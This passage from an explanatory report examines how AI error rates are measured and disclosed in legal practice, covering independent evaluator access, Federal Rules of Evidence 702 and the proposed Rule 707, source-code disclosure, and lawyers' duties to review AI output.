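| Legal research, 2024 | University researchers | Written questions, some with false premises | Counted separately as incomplete | Named products, since changed |
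| Voting, June 2026 | A nonprofit | Ten states with changing or disputed rules | A separate category | Six named models |
| Voting, October 2026 | A nonprofit and its contractor | Common searches applied to close races | Higher in Spanish than in English | Named products |
| Epoch's tasks | The organisation whose work it was | Regular work, with no easy subset | Missing work earns no credit | Named models |
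| NIST's face searches | A government institute | Official photographs, both clear and poor | Unreadable photographs count as misses | Algorithms that developers submit |
| Waymo's record | The company | Whatever the cars met on the road | Depends on crash reporting | Many versions combined |
| Known samples | One chemist | One sound result and five flawed copies | None | Unknown |

NIST's tests are the strongest on independence and scale, but a police force may be running an older algorithm than the one the developer submitted. Waymo's record is the most realistic, but Waymo's own staff chose the comparison. The June voting test documents its versions and answer key well, and the full data is available to other researchers, but the test covers only a selected set of questions and states.

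Users of published benchmarks often cannot make even this comparison. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed a set of AI benchmarks in October 2026, it graded one as verified and three as flawed. Four others did not provide enough information for a verdict.

### Access for outside evaluators

Independent testers can question a public chatbot without permission, but they need the developer's cooperation to study a model before its release or to see training records and internal tests. In late 2026 the two leading American developers widened that access.

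In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

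It is important that Anthropic cannot veto publication, because otherwise it could release only the good results. Redactions are a smaller risk, but they could remove a detail that readers need, such as how many test cases the evaluators ran. A delay of a few months can make a result obsolete if the company replaces the model in the meantime. The agreed scope also limits what outsiders can find, since an evaluator who is allowed to examine only one kind of failure cannot report how common the others are.

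Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. But bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR depends on Anthropic for access. METR's staff also focus on dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, so the legal-aid office would still have to test for missed deadlines itself, or persuade its vendor to let someone else run the test and publish the result.

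## What do courts and professional rules require?

Courts could give vendors a reason to publish error rates by refusing to accept AI output without them. US evidence rules come close to this when an expert witness relies on an AI system, but not when AI output is offered without an expert. Lawyers who use AI in their own work face different rules, which mostly require them to review the output carefully.

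### Rule 702 and AI output without an expert

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in federal trials. The side that offers an expert must show the judge that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. Neither the rule nor the *Daubert* decision that shaped it sets a maximum error rate.

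Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts had left these questions to the jury. A 2023 amendment therefore spelled out that the judge must first find it more likely than not that the testimony meets every requirement. That standard describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable, not how often the method must be right. The amendment's official note adds that judges considering forensic testimony should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate.

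Judges already ask similar questions about experts who use AI. Papers that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) prepared for its May meeting describe *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a trust in New York. An expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check his calculation of damages, but he could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot worked. In a small test of repeatability, the court entered the same prompt several times and got a different value each time, which was a good reason for doubt. The court found no evidence that Copilot was reliable and did not trust the expert's figures.

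In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a federal court admitted the testimony of an engineer who had asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions. He had already reached them through his own analysis, so the court saw little risk in the extra check.

Rule 702 leaves a gap when there is no expert to question. Suppose a landlord's bookkeeper runs a tenant's bank and rent records through an AI program, which concludes that the tenant missed six payments. An accountant who gave that opinion in court would have to satisfy Rule 702. The bookkeeper only reports what the program produced, so the rule does not clearly apply. The landlord might submit the printout with a certificate instead of a witness. The certificate would show that the printout came from the program, but not that the program was right. State courts hear most eviction cases, but many of them use rules modelled on the federal ones.

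The hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people told them, does not clearly help either, because a program is not a person. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces a summary of work by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

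### The proposed Rule 707

In August 2025 the committee published a draft Rule 707, which would have applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. After public comment, the committee considered three new versions in May 2026. One would require an expert to establish reliability to the judge, and another would also require an expert to testify at trial. Members preferred the third, which would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence but would let the judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

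The redraft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of everything a machine generates, and it requires the side offering the evidence to give reasonable notice. It exempts facts that a judge can accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps. A draft note lists what judges should usually consider, and each item has an equivalent for the landlord's program:

| What the judge would consider | Question about the landlord's program |
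|---|---|
| Whether the inputs, including training data, suit the people in the case | Did the program learn from records like this tenant's, with part of the rent coming from a charity? |
| Whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances | Has anyone tested it on late and partial payments? |
| What records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output | Did the bookkeeper save her instructions, and does a second run find the same six payments? |
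| Whether independent bodies have evaluated it, and whether they and the opponent have access | Has anyone besides the vendor tested it, and can the tenant's lawyer do so? |
| Whether the opponent knows enough about how and why it works | Has the landlord disclosed as much as an accountant would have to? |

Often nobody can explain how an AI system reached a particular result. In most such cases, the note advises judges to find that the side offering the evidence has not shown the method to be reliable. But that side can overcome the problem by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. In exceptional cases, convincing studies might be enough without an expert.

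The draft therefore treats explanation as the normal route and measured accuracy as an alternative. PCAST took nearly the opposite view of forensic methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, and held that only black-box studies could establish their validity. The draft also does not define a "low" error rate or require a separate rate for false positives. The tenant would care mostly about false positives, because each one would mean she was accused of missing a payment she had made.

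Legal scholars disagree about whether testing can replace explanation. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, whose article the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules excerpted, argue that judges must be able to trace how a system reached its conclusion. They cite an image program that seemed to recognise horses but was detecting a copyright tag in the corner of the horse pictures. That is a good reason to look inside a system, but a tester who thought to try pictures of horses without the tag could also have exposed the shortcut.

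Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney would accept independent tests in place of a full explanation. They borrow a question from two computer scientists, who ask whether you would rather trust a new aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe or a well-maintained one that has completed 100 safe flights. But by the zero-failure bound, 100 safe flights are compatible with a crash rate of almost 3 percent, so a sensible passenger would want the explanation too. Feigenson and Carney also concede that nobody appears to have run tests of generative AI that would satisfy *Daubert*.

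### Why the proposal stalled

The committee received 59 written comments on the first draft. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Some commenters wanted an expert in every case. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warned that the proposed rule would probably encourage lawyers to introduce unreliable evidence. Lawyers might take a rule about AI evidence offered without an expert as permission to leave the expert out. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which represents corporations and the lawyers who defend them, raised a related concern in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that even if a judge admits the output, the other side may have nobody to cross-examine about it.

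Others replied that always requiring an expert was too strict, because unbiased validation tests could show that a system was reliable. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, since it might cover emails and faxes. In testimony for a January hearing, one witness wanted standards written for machines instead of ones borrowed from human experts (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The committee's adviser objected that the same AI output would then face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

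The Justice Department preferred to have no Rule 707, arguing that judges could already require an expert and that the problem had not yet appeared in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing AI evidence. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* records the college's support for the rule, on the ground that AI output often works like expert testimony.

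Both the department and the defenders have an interest in the answer, since prosecutors offer this evidence and defenders have to challenge it. The committee's papers include *Gatlin v. Welle*, in which a man sued the St. Louis police after a mistaken face recognition match led to his arrest and jailing. The officers had no training in the software. The case supports the defenders' worry by showing how much harm untrained users can do, but it concerned an arrest rather than evidence at trial, so it doesn't show how often the gap affects verdicts.

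Another solution, proposed by Bellin, is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Judges could then use the existing exceptions to decide which statements to admit. This would stop the officer from simply repeating ChatGPT's conclusion, but judges would still need a way to tell a reliable system from an unreliable one.

In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee arranged an October symposium with technical experts and lawyers to discuss the redraft and a separate proposal on deepfakes. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. For now, the landlord's lawyer can try to introduce the printout through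 the bookkeeper, and the judge will decide whether to admit it.

International criminal investigators have considered a different standard, called "explainable-enough". Two organisations, Fénix and Starling Lab, proposed it in 2025, and the committee's papers excerpt their proposal. Investigators would record which tools they used and make their work as reproducible as they could, without having to explain every step inside a model. They would also look for independent evidence of the same fact, which checks the answer instead of the method. For example, a face match becomes much stronger if phone records also place the suspect at the scene. But the method's error rate still matters when there is no other evidence, and the two organisations warn that demanding too much corroboration could leave useful evidence unused.

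### Can the other side test the software?

A published error rate is more convincing if opponents can check it. Feigenson and Carney report that developers test their own models regularly, but that the AI programs used in the justice system have had little independent evaluation. One reason is that companies keep some of the code secret.

Defence lawyers can have trouble even finding out what the software did. In one case in the committee's papers, prosecutors wanted to use spreadsheets of messages from Sky ECC, an encrypted phone service. European police had used several programs, possibly including AI, to decrypt and organise the messages. Defence experts said that the spreadsheets were not the original data and that someone had modified them several times. Prosecutors had only a general certificate about where the files came from, and they said they had no technical knowledge of how the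 police had captured and decrypted the messages. The court refused to admit the records without further proof of their accuracy.

Owens distinguished between kinds of phone evidence. A program that makes an exact copy of a phone may need no expert, because anyone can compare the copy with the phone. If an AI tool then searches the copy for patterns or infers who the owner's key contacts were, the defence needs to know how often such inferences are wrong.

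Some courts have ordered companies to open their code. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence access to the source code of the DNA software TrueAllele, under a protective order. Reading the code can reveal a programming mistake, but not the program's error rate. To measure that rate, the defence's expert would need to run the program on DNA mixtures whose contributors she already knew.

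To address this, the draft note to Rule 707 would have courts consider whether opponents and independent evaluators can get "meaningfully available research licenses". The draft would also place the burden of proof on whoever offers the evidence. In the LinkedIn case, by contrast, the plaintiffs had to identify a specific deficiency before the court would order disclosure of the error estimates, but a party may never find a deficiency without first seeing such test results.

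### What lawyers must do before relying on AI

The legal-aid office does not offer its summaries as evidence, so Rules 702 and 707 do not apply to them. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in 2024, covers lawyers' own use of AI. Williams explains that under the opinion, lawyers should understand a tool's capabilities and limitations and adjust their checking to the tool and the task. They may check less if prior testing gives them a "reasonable basis" for relying on the results.

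The opinion does not set an error rate or a number of tests. The office's 50 clean checks would be a poor basis for trusting the tool with deadlines, because even under ideal assumptions they leave an upper limit of 5.8 percent on the error rate. Perhaps few of those files contained a deadline.

Suppose instead that the lawyers test the current version on 300 randomly chosen files that each contain a deadline, and the tool finds every one. The upper limit on its miss rate is 1 percent. If 1,000 of the year's files contain a deadline, the tool could still miss about ten. This result might justify skipping a second full reading if staff also enter each deadline by hand when the notice arrives. It would not be enough if the summary were the client's only protection against a missed deadline.

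The test would also justify less checking only for the task that was tested. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then asks it to draft arguments from a much larger set of long ones. The lawyer has never tested the tool on the new task, though her experience may feel like a reasonable basis for checking less.

New York's court system adopted a policy on AI in court filings, effective June 2026, that includes a model rule individual judges may adopt. Under that rule, lawyers and people representing themselves must "carefully review" any filing they prepare with AI and make sure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. They must do this even if the AI tool has performed well in tests. By signing the filing, they certify that they have done the review, and a judge may punish them if they have not.

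The rule is most specific about invented material. It is less help with omissions, such as a binding decision that the AI missed.

### Does procedure take the place of evidence?

Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, argued in July 2026 that legal institutions need to know how often AI tools fail at particular legal tasks. Because they can't find that evidence, they require training, checklists and signatures instead, which Williams considers a category error.

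The New York records that Williams studied include the state bar association's ethics guidelines, which tell lawyers to vet AI tools for reliability and accuracy while acknowledging that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. The state's court system approves AI tools for its own staff, but approval means that a tool is technologically safe, not that it is suitable for any particular task. Another report tells legal aid organisations to track their own error rates, although they have little money or expertise to do so. After the false filings in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the court ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI. A course can teach him to check citations, but not how often his tool invents them if nobody has measured it.

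Defenders of these rules can reply that, even without an error rate, a duty to review makes a particular person responsible for the filing and catches some mistakes. Williams accepts both points. A lawyer who may have to pay for a false citation has a strong reason to look it up, and if she doesn't, her client knows who is responsible.

The reply is convincing for invented cases, because a lawyer can look up every case in a brief. It is weaker for omissions and subtle misreadings, which even a conscientious reviewer may miss. A signature shows who is responsible for such an error but does little to prevent it.

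Holding the signer responsible also achieves less when the signer cannot judge the work. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92 percent of their civil legal problems, and notes that for some people an AI model is the only help available. Where a judge has adopted New York's rule, a tenant who represents herself must sign the same certification as a lawyer. Punishing her for citing an invented case may deter others from careless filing, but it would not teach her to recognise when the AI has misread a real one.

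Williams goes too far in suggesting that legal aid offices should not have to measure reliability at all, because no public benchmark is likely to match this office's mix of long files, poor scans and Spanish documents. But Williams also proposes a practical way to share the work, in which computer scientists would build standard tests and software that offices could run on their own files. The office would still have to establish the right answers, but it would not have to design the test from scratch.

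Computer scientists and lawyers have cooperated successfully on software that sorts documents for lawsuits. Computer scientists devised the methods for measuring its errors, lawyers supplied the legal knowledge, and courts accepted the results. Williams cautions that an error rate is not always the right standard for other legal work. A court that might accept software that misses 5 percent of the relevant documents would still reject a brief in which 5 percent of the cases are invented.
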